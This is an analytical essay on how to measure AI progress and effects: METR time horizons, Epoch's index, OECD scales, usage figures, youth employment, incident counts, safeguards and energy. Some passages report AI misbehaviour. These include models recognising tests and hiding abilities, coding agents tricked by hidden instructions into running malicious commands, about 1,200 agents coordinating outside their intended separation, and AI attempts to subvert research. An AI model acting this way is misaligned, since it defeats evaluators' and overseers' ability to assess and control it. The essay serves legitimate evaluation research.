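METR's method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and it has too few hard tasks for the best models. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above that length.

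Choices in the analysis also matter more at this end of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that allowing for noise in the human times might lower the highest horizons by about 30%. In January, a new set of tasks had already raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The same update cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year.

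Other critics question the logistic curve used to estimate the horizons. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes although it solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. The model solved none of those lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down, and the estimate relied on just 14 samples in that part of the range. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* finds no strong theoretical reason for a logistic shape, but reports that it predicts results at least as well as the alternatives. It also finds that other reasonable curves give substantially different horizons.

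The trend has held up better than the individual estimates, which depend heavily on which tasks the testers picked. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of unusual machine-learning problems. It estimates a time horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of five months.

METR released longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about 10-fold growth a year.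 *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, had predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

### The OECD's scales of human ability

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators start from human abilities rather than existing tests. The OECD developed them with more than 50 experts and published a beta version in June 2025. There are nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, from abilities that computers have had for years up to full equivalence with humans. Experts describe each level, then place current systems on the scales using test results where these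 exist and their own judgement where they don't.

In the beta version, leading systems reached level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and level 2 in the other five areas. An education or labour ministry can easily understand these ratings. The ratings also cover abilities that many jobs need but software tests leave out, such as handling objects or noticing that a colleague is upset.

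The disadvantage is that the scales are coarse. The levels are ordered, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so averaging the nine ratings into "AI is at level 2.4" would be meaningless. Two experts may also read the same description differently. The ratings also go out of date quickly. They used evidence up to November 2024, 20 months before the UN Panel's report, and a time horizon that doubles every 4.6 months grows about 20-fold in that period. A system could improve that much on software tasks and might still be at the same level for problem solving. The scales are too coarse to be the main measure in a yearly report on the pace of change, but they would show readers how much of human ability the other measures leave out.

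### Reading the Panel's chart

The UN Panel placed the ECI and METR's time horizon side by side in one figure, adapted from a page by Epoch AI. The index rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year since then. The time horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. To turn a doubling time into growth per year, divide 12 by the number of months and raise 2 to that power:

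2^(12 ÷ 6.6) = 2^1.82 ≈ 3.5

2^(12 ÷ 4.6) = 2^2.61 ≈ 6.1

The best systems' task length therefore grew about 3.5-fold a year before the break and 6.1-fold after it. According to the figure's heading, horizons have been doubling "almost 50% faster". That is right for the number of doublings per year (2.61 against 1.82), but compounding makes the difference in task length much larger. Over three years, the older rate gives 44-fold growth and the newer one 227-fold.

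The executive summary gives a doubling time of "four to seven months", which seems to combine a slower rate from an earlier period with a faster recent one. Readers are likely to read the range as uncertainty about the current pace. A minister who used seven months to plan for 2027 would be relying on a rate that stopped fitting the data in 2024.

The two halves of the figure roughly agree, although one shows index points rising in a straight line and the other shows the time horizon growing exponentially. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the index implies a doubling every 7.4 months before the break and every 3.9 months after it, compared with METR's 6.6 and 4.6 months. This agreement is some reassurance, but less than two independent measurements would provide, because both rely on similar models and favour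 tasks that a program can mark.

The dates of the breaks are less reliable. Epoch AI detects an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at one point, but its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. The current rate also varies with the starting date and the tests included. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI now estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 since August 2025. The sequence 15.3, 14 and 16.4 is therefore not evidence of a slowdown followed by a recovery.

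Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a newer claim of acceleration from METR, which found after 11 weeks at Anthropic that its internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period begins in March 2024, about where the Panel's faster line starts, so this would be a further speed-up beyond the one in the figure. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the gains, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually low. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so an assessment body could report the result as METR's judgement but couldn't check it.

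The table gives examples of what each measure could support in the text of an assessment.

| Measure | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | "The best models answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond correctly." | "AI can do the work of a scientist with a doctorate." |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | "On a scale built from about 40 tests, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before." | "AI is 15% more capable than a year ago." |
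| METR's time horizon | "The length of checkable software task at which the best agents succeed half the time is doubling every few months." | "An AI agent can replace a programmer for a week." |
| OECD scales | "In late 2024 leading systems were at level 3 of 5 in language and level 2 in social interaction." | "AI is halfway to human ability." |

### Work that a program can't mark

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had the best score but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% look very similar. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need far more tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, as it acknowledges. It reports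 similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single horizon for "AI" would therefore be meaningless even if the trend were the same everywhere.

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that can be verified and on open-ended ones. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks also need answers that a program can check, so developers train models most effectively on the work that the tests measure. Scores can therefore rise quickly while judgement improves slowly.

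In its newest tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

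OpenAI has published data on tasks that its researchers actually hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Fitting METR's curve to the figures for the two lengths, with each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, gives these horizons:

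| Threshold | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts OpenAI's fuller data and also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. He finds that this horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. By his calculation, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

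Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give agents vague or impossible tasks, and they may have started delegating harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. But these explanations probably don't account for a 33-fold difference. The benchmark horizon looks like a poor guide to the length of real tasks that agents can finish today. The doubling time at 50% success is close to the Panel's 4.6 months, so the benchmark may be a much better guide to the pace of change, at least for work that tolerates frequent failure.

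Better measures of open-ended work exist, but they cost more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The result is an amount rather than a pass or fail, but the method still needs a goal that a computer can measure, so people have to mark work without one.

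### Models that recognise a test

All of these measures rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it recognises the test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and the UN Panel sees it growing in leading systems. A model might recognise a test from an unusually tidy task, invented names or a scoring script among the files. It could then hide dangerous abilities and follow rules that it would otherwise break.

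Capability measures mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. A model can deliberately fail a long programming task, but it can't fake solving one unless it has memorised the answer or tricked the scoring program. High scores that survive checks for both are therefore good evidence of ability, whether or not the model believed it was being tested, while low scores are weaker evidence of inability. An assessment body can write that the best systems can do "at least" this much, but it should be much more careful about writing "AI cannot yet", especially for abilities that would lead a developer or a government to restrict the model.

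Evaluators have some ways to check whether a low score understates what a model can do. They can train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks, because a sudden jump in its score would suggest that the model had been holding back. They can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, although the Panel cautions that this helps only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also compare test results with what the model does for real users after release, but developers hold those records and have no common standard for sharing them without exposing users' private data.

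## Measuring use, harm and safeguards

A capability test can be repeated on the same model, but AI spreads through a country only once, and there is no copy of that country without AI to compare it with. A change in figures on use, harm or safeguards may therefore have causes other than AI. These figures are often partial counts, because the companies that sell AI hold most of the records of how people use it and what goes wrong. They also depend on each other, since a rise in reported harm is hard to interpret without knowing how many more people are using AI.

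### How many people use AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a figure of over a billion weekly users in its report. The closest thing to a source is a footnote, where the Panel explains that OpenAI reported nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, other large providers reported hundreds of millions, and nobody publishes a total across platforms. The Panel must have inferred its total.

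The inference is reasonable, but it gives only a lower bound. Suppose three services have 900, 500 and 300 million weekly users. The total number of people using AI could be anywhere from 900 million, if everyone on the two smaller services also uses the largest, to 1.7 billion, if nobody uses more than one. "Over a billion" is near the bottom of that range and is probably right. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). Google's figure can't be added to that, because Alphabet reports more than a billion *monthly* users for its Gemini app, which includes people who opened it only once that month.

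All these totals count a person who asked one question the same as a person who works with a chatbot all day. They also leave out people who run an open model on their own computer, since the developer can't see who uses a downloaded model.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and it counts each firm once, whatever its size. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and one has 910, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, but 91% of employees work for a firm that has, and perhaps a third of all employees use it themselves. A low adoption rate among firms can therefore coexist with widespread use among workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers used AI. The Census survey's question on AI also changed in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins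 of Work* (2026) notes, so a jump around that month may come from the wording.

Developers can show what people do with AI in more detail than surveys can. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by the job task they relate to, and separates uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it. But it covers only one company's customers, and Claude does the sorting. The March 2025 release included only the consumer app, while later ones add traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. If the share of uses that replace a person's work rose between those releases, the added traffic might be the whole reason.

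A report can easily present findings about one product as findings about AI in general. The Panel reports that one in four chatbot conversations relates to health or wellness, but the study it cites covers only the public's use of a single general-purpose chatbot. People probably ask coding assistants about their health much less often.

For a yearly assessment, a household survey with the same questions in every country would be a better main indicator than company totals, because it counts people instead of accounts and can record how often they use AI and what they use it for. It would be slow and expensive, and would miss countries that can't pay for it. The Panel argues that governments need to update their statistical systems and that developers should give statisticians more access to their data. Until that happens, a body could publish the worldwide total as a minimum and omit growth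 rates.

### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

Effects on jobs are harder to measure than AI use, because employment rises and falls for many reasons. One study found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, while another found near-zero effects in Denmark. The Panel attributes the difference to institutions, but the two studies differ in much more than country.

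| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from clients of the payroll company ADP | Surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, linked to official records |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Comparison | Occupations more and less exposed to AI | Workers and workplaces by their adoption of chatbots |
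| Outcome | Number of people employed, by age | Earnings and recorded hours |
| Result | A 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | Near zero; effects above 2% ruled out |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by how much of their work a language model could do, using ratings that GPT-4 produced, and divide them into five groups. They then follow the number of young people employed in each. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

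0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell 11% in the exposed occupations and grew 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, but this gap is not a 19% fall in jobs. The exposed occupations held about 57% of this age group's jobs at the start, so the group's total employment changed by 0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%.

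The Panel's 15% and the new 19% also come from different calculations. The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a statistical estimate of 13%, and the November revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave 16%. Both estimates allowed for changes affecting whole firms, and the Panel's "roughly 15%" falls between them. The August 2026 version switched to the simpler comparison above, which gives 15% for the data to July 2025. On that measure the gap widened from 15% to 19%, and starting from the earlier 13% would exaggerate the change.

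Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much of the gap AI caused. In a related calculation, they found that young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this difference to 9 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8. The standard error of that last estimate is nearly 6 points, so the true difference could be zero. But controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect, if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

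Google economists blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). Rising rates probably hurt some of these occupations, but the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and allowing for interest rates alone hardly changes the estimate.

### Different institutions or different quantities

The Panel's Danish source is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period, so that whatever affected both groups cancels out. Their updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reaches the same result, although most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and workers reported being more productive.

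Broad American measures so far resemble the Danish ones, which would be unexpected if institutions explained the contrast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both the Danish research and an American study that also found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. In the ADP records, employment across all ages grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall, which is at most a mild slowdown. The large American effect appears only among the youngest workers.

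The decline in young workers' employment also comes mostly from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs no more often than others, but employers hired fewer of them. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also finds a decline among young workers without higher unemployment among them, which suggests that fewer are entering these occupations, although some may have moved to others. Surveys of people at work leave out graduates who were never hired, so the Danish earnings and hours could stay flat even if entry-level hiring fell.

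The Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* counts against this explanation because it also finds no effect on total earnings and hours, either at whole workplaces or in early-career jobs. If a workplace stopped hiring juniors, its total hours should fall unless older staff made up the difference. But the Danish data end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

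*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Junior hiring can therefore decline while total headcount stays flat in the same country, under the same institutions. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown.

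The two studies measured different quantities at different dates, and this seems to explain more of the contrast than the Panel acknowledges. Institutions may still matter, but we can't tell from these two studies. A direct test would be to count Danish workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations up to 2026, as was done in the American study. Denmark's official records should make that possible.

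The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes the American series regularly, so an assessment body could cite it every year. Ideally, the body would report the 11% fall and the 10% rise alongside the gap, add the hiring rate, and state that the cause isn't established. Company announcements would be a poor substitute. The Panel warns of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, especially when employers attribute layoffs to it.

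### Counting harm

The two best-known trackers of AI incidents both depend largely on the press. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan news articles worldwide, select those about harm or near-harm from AI, and group articles about the same event. This is fast and covers many sources. The tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity. Members of the public submit reports to that database, usually with news coverage attached, and people check the entries, but it misses incidents that nobody submits.

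These trackers mostly miss harms that journalists don't cover. A fake video of a president makes the news in several languages, but when an algorithm wrongly rejects a family's benefits claim, the family may never learn that software was involved. Coverage is also thinner in countries with few reporters, and editors may lose interest once a type of harm becomes common.

Figures from the Panel suggest how far incident counts can fall short of the number of people harmed. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. The Panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. News stories could cover only a small fraction of those cases. Surveys are far better than incident databases at measuring common harms that victims know about.

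Even a complete list would need a denominator. Suppose a tracker records 200 incidents in a year when 0.5 billion people use AI, and 400 in a later year when 1.5 billion do:

200 ÷ 0.5 = 400 incidents per billion users

400 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 267 incidents per billion users

The count has doubled and the rate per user has fallen by a third. If the average user also sends twice as many messages as before, the risk per message has fallen by two-thirds.

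But the tracker's 200 and 400 are reported incidents, and the share that gets reported may have changed. The same counts would appear if there were 4,000 incidents in both years and the reported share rose from 5% to 10%, in which case harm didn't increase. They would also appear if incidents tripled to 12,000 and the reported share fell to a little over 3%, in which case the rate per user stayed the same.

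Comparing two lists of incidents gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Epidemiologists and ecologists estimate the total number of cases by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of cases on both. If one tracker has 300 incidents, another has 200 and they share 60, the estimated total is 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Two trackers that both rely on news reports will share more cases than chance would produce, so the estimate will be too low. The method would work better if one list came from a different kind of source, such as hospital records or the serious-incident reports that EU law will require.

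The rate of harm per user is useful to a user or a regulator of a single product who wants to know whether using AI is getting safer. The number of cases matters more when the harm needs a response, because police units and helplines have to deal with every case, and a falling rate doesn't by itself reduce their workload. The number of users is also the wrong denominator when the victims aren't users. A girl whose classmates make a fake nude picture of her may never have used a chatbot, so the natural denominator is the number of girls.

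Neither number is much use for the most severe events. In the Hugging Face breach of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated over a makeshift message board, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A tracker would probably count that as one incident, the same as a chatbot giving bad tax advice. A body that publishes incident counts should break them down by severity and describe the worst cases individually.

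### Risks that have not materialised

Some of the risks that worry governments most have produced no disasters to count. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem, and in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 they broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, such as a valve that sticks, estimated the probability of each one and combined them. If a pump fails once in 100 demands and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail once in 10,000 demands. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this method transfers badly to AI because it assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. A language model that works in open-ended settings can fail in ways nobody listed, or in ways that hide the error.

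Assessors can instead watch for conditions that would make a disaster more likely. One such condition is AI systems taking over the work of improving AI, which could speed up progress and leave people with less understanding of what they are building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this shift. Some measure how far the automation has gone, and others measure whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research. A third set covers the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much human checking the work needs and how much it gets. The paper rates most of the metrics for feasibility and commercial sensitivity. The table lists eight of them.

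| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| How researchers divide their time, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers, by team, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Share of sabotage attempts that oversight catches in staged trials | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
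| Defects in AI-written work, by how closely people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Role of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |

The metrics that are easiest to collect and least sensitive are the least informative about oversight. A company can publish test scores and staff surveys at little cost, and good results help it recruit. Measuring whether people still catch errors requires new tracking systems, and the results could embarrass the company. If companies choose what to publish, they will mostly publish test scores and surveys.

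Some of the 14 metrics are also hard to interpret alone. The number of researchers might fall because AI does their work or because funding ran out. It might even rise as AI takes over more tasks, if people are still needed for the rest. A drop in recorded subversion attempts could mean that AI systems are behaving better or that they are hiding their attempts better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the metrics together. For example, a growing role for AI in major decisions combined with increasing defects in its work is more worrying than either change alone.

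Chan, Winter and colleagues describe companies' actual reporting as "incomplete and uneven". Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In the statements that Chan, Winter and colleagues quote, OpenAI and Google describe how widely staff use AI but don't measure how much work it does, although OpenAI has separately published success rates on research tasks. Google's parent company has also reported that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. "New code" and "approved code" may not mean the same thing, so the two companies' percentages can't safely be ranked. These percentages also measure only how much of the code AI writes, and people may still make nearly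 all the decisions when AI writes 80% of the lines.

Sarma and colleagues describe companies' reluctance to report as a collective action problem. If only one company publishes its level of automation, it may help its competitors or attract regulators, while companies that stay silent lose nothing. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI use inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Their co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which suggests some support within the industry. Bengio is also a co-author, so the UN Panel couldn't treat the paper as independent of its co-chair.

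Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that sensitive figures could also be published as industry totals. But because there are so few leading companies, each could subtract its own number and learn a good deal about the others. An auditor could instead publish a range, such as "between a tenth and a third of research work", which would be enough for governments to see when the trend approaches a level they have agreed to act on. Sarma and colleagues suggest one such level, saying that planners who expected slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

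### What expert judgement adds

Someone still has to judge what such figures mean for the chance of a catastrophe. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because it judged that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

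An incident count could not have shown that, since zero catastrophes would be expected both from a well-controlled model and from one too weak to do damage. The two cases call for different responses, because the second is reassuring only until models improve. METR had also seen examples that the public version of Anthropic's report left out, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

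Judgements like this have weaknesses. Outsiders can't repeat the review because Anthropic controls access to the evidence. Experts' numerical estimates also depend on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues report that survey estimates of when AI will outperform people can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the same definition is framed. An assessment body that uses expert judgement should publish the exact question, the evidence the experts saw and what they couldn't see. It should also ask the experts what would change their minds. In METR's case, a large gain in the models' capabilities presumably would, and an assessment body can track that.

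### Whether safeguards work

The Panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics and voluntary commitments by developers. It finds that they are fragmented, that most operate at company level, and that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools, and others track only inputs, such as money spent or training programmes held, so the number of instruments a government adopts does not show whether people are safer.

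Technical safeguards are somewhat easier to test because a tester can attack them. The Panel cites research in which hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. This figure measures an outcome, but it is the worst case, and a repeat test would need to use the same attacks to be comparable.

A law needs a different kind of test. Consider a hypothetical rule that chatbots must direct users who mention suicide to a helpline. Counting the companies that have a written policy would measure an input. A first usable indicator would be the share of standard test conversations in which the chatbot actually refers the user to help. Outside testers would measure it before and after the rule, both in the country that adopted it and in one that didn't. If the share rose from 60% to 85% in the first country and from 60% to 75% in the second,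 the rule's effect would be about 10 percentage points:

(85 − 60) − (75 − 60) = 10

The other 15 points would have come anyway, perhaps because the models improved. This comparison applies the Danish method to a safeguard. The method fails if companies change their chatbots everywhere in response to one country's law, since the comparison country then benefits too. Models may also recognise test conversations, so testers would have to check the results against a sample of real conversations, with private details removed.

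Several countries would have to agree on the test conversations before the rule takes effect, because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards. Arranging this agreement is probably the most useful contribution an international body could make, even if it never judged any laws. It could start with two or three instruments that many countries are adopting at different times, and leave most of the 40 unmeasured for now.

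### Energy, water and emissions

The environmental effects of AI are physical and in principle easy to measure, but the Panel reports a lack of standardised measurement and reporting across the life cycle. That cycle runs from mining and chip making through training and daily use to discarded hardware. Companies that count different parts of it can publish very different figures for similar systems.

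Reported emissions depend heavily on the accounting method. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. That causes about 44,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 526,000 tonnes on a coal-heavy grid that emits 600 grams. The owner may also buy certificates from a wind farm elsewhere and report almost no emissions. Each of these figures may be accurate, but adding up figures from companies that use different rules would produce a meaningless total.

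A first usable indicator would probably be the electricity that large AI data centres use each year, by country. Operators already meter it, and auditors could check their figures against the utility's records. The definition would need a minimum data centre size, a rule that cooling and everything else on the site counts, and a method for separating out AI's share where a building also houses other computing. Statisticians could then calculate emissions from the electricity used and the local grid, using the same method for every country. Water use needs a separate figure for each region, because taking a litre from a dry river basin does more harm than taking it from a wet one. Mining and electronic waste could wait for a later edition, provided the report states that it leaves them out.

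The indicator should be total energy consumption, with energy per request as a supplement. The Panel notes that greater use may cancel out gains in efficiency. If the energy per request halves while the number of requests triples, the total rises by half.

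## One number, a composite index or a dashboard

Total electricity use and energy per request both measure the same subject, and an assessment body soon collects dozens of such measures. It can choose one number to represent the rest, combine several into a *composite index*, or show them side by side in a *dashboard*.

A single number is easy to remember, and governments can set targets with it, but whatever it leaves out tends to drop out of the discussion. A composite index covers more and still gives a headline figure and a ranking, but its makers have to choose a weight for each component, and few readers look those weights up. A dashboard shows the indicators separately, so readers can weigh them for themselves and check each figure against its source. It gives no overall score, so people who want one will work out their own.

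Climate policy has combined unlike things into one number for over thirty years, and the scientists who introduced that number no longer recommend it.

### The global warming potential

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they trap heat and how long they stay in the air. The *global warming potential* (GWP) converts each of them into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. It compares a single release, or pulse, of one kilogram of the gas with a pulse of one kilogram of carbon dioxide:

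GWP over *H* years = (warming effect of the gas, summed over *H* years) ÷ (warming effect of carbon dioxide, summed over *H* years)

The warming effect here is *radiative forcing*, the change the gas causes in the Earth's energy balance. Carbon dioxide has a GWP of 1 by definition, so a tonne of a gas with a GWP of 30 counts as 30 tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent". The current values come from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 assessment.

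| Gas | *H* = 20 years | *H* = 100 years | *H* = 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methane from fossil fuels | 82.5 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| Methane from other sources, such as cattle | 79.7 | 27.0 | 7.2 |
| Nitrous oxide | 273 | 273 | 130 |

Methane loses weight as *H* grows because it breaks down quickly. Its lifetime is 11.8 years, so if it decays at a steady rate, a pulse does about 82% of its century's warming in the first 20 years:

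(1 − e^(−20 ÷ 11.8)) ÷ (1 − e^(−100 ÷ 11.8)) ≈ 0.82

Carbon dioxide's cumulative effect over 100 years is more than three times its effect over 20. Methane's effect relative to carbon dioxide therefore falls from 82.5 times over 20 years to 29.8 times over 100. Nitrous oxide lasts about 109 years, and its effect relative to carbon dioxide is the same over both periods.

The choice of *H* can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can afford either to plug gas leaks that release a million tonnes of methane or to prevent 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Over 20 years the methane counts as 82.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so plugging the leaks is better. Over 100 years it counts as 29.8 million, so preventing the carbon dioxide emissions is better. The two calculations use the same physics and differ only in how much weight they give to warming after the first 20 years.

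Economists express that kind of preference as a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a harm counts for less with each year of delay. The UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), a report on a meeting between IPCC scientists and the governments in the UN climate convention, matches a 100-year horizon to a discount rate of 3 to 5%, and a 20-year horizon to one above 10%. At 3%, damage 50 years from now counts for 23% as much as the same damage today, and at 10% it counts for less than 1%. These matches are rough because they depend on how fast damage grows with temperature. Sarofim and Giordano's *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates* describes an earlier study that put the rate for a 100-year horizon at 1.75%. Measurement can't settle which discount rate a government should use.

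### From an illustration to a treaty rule

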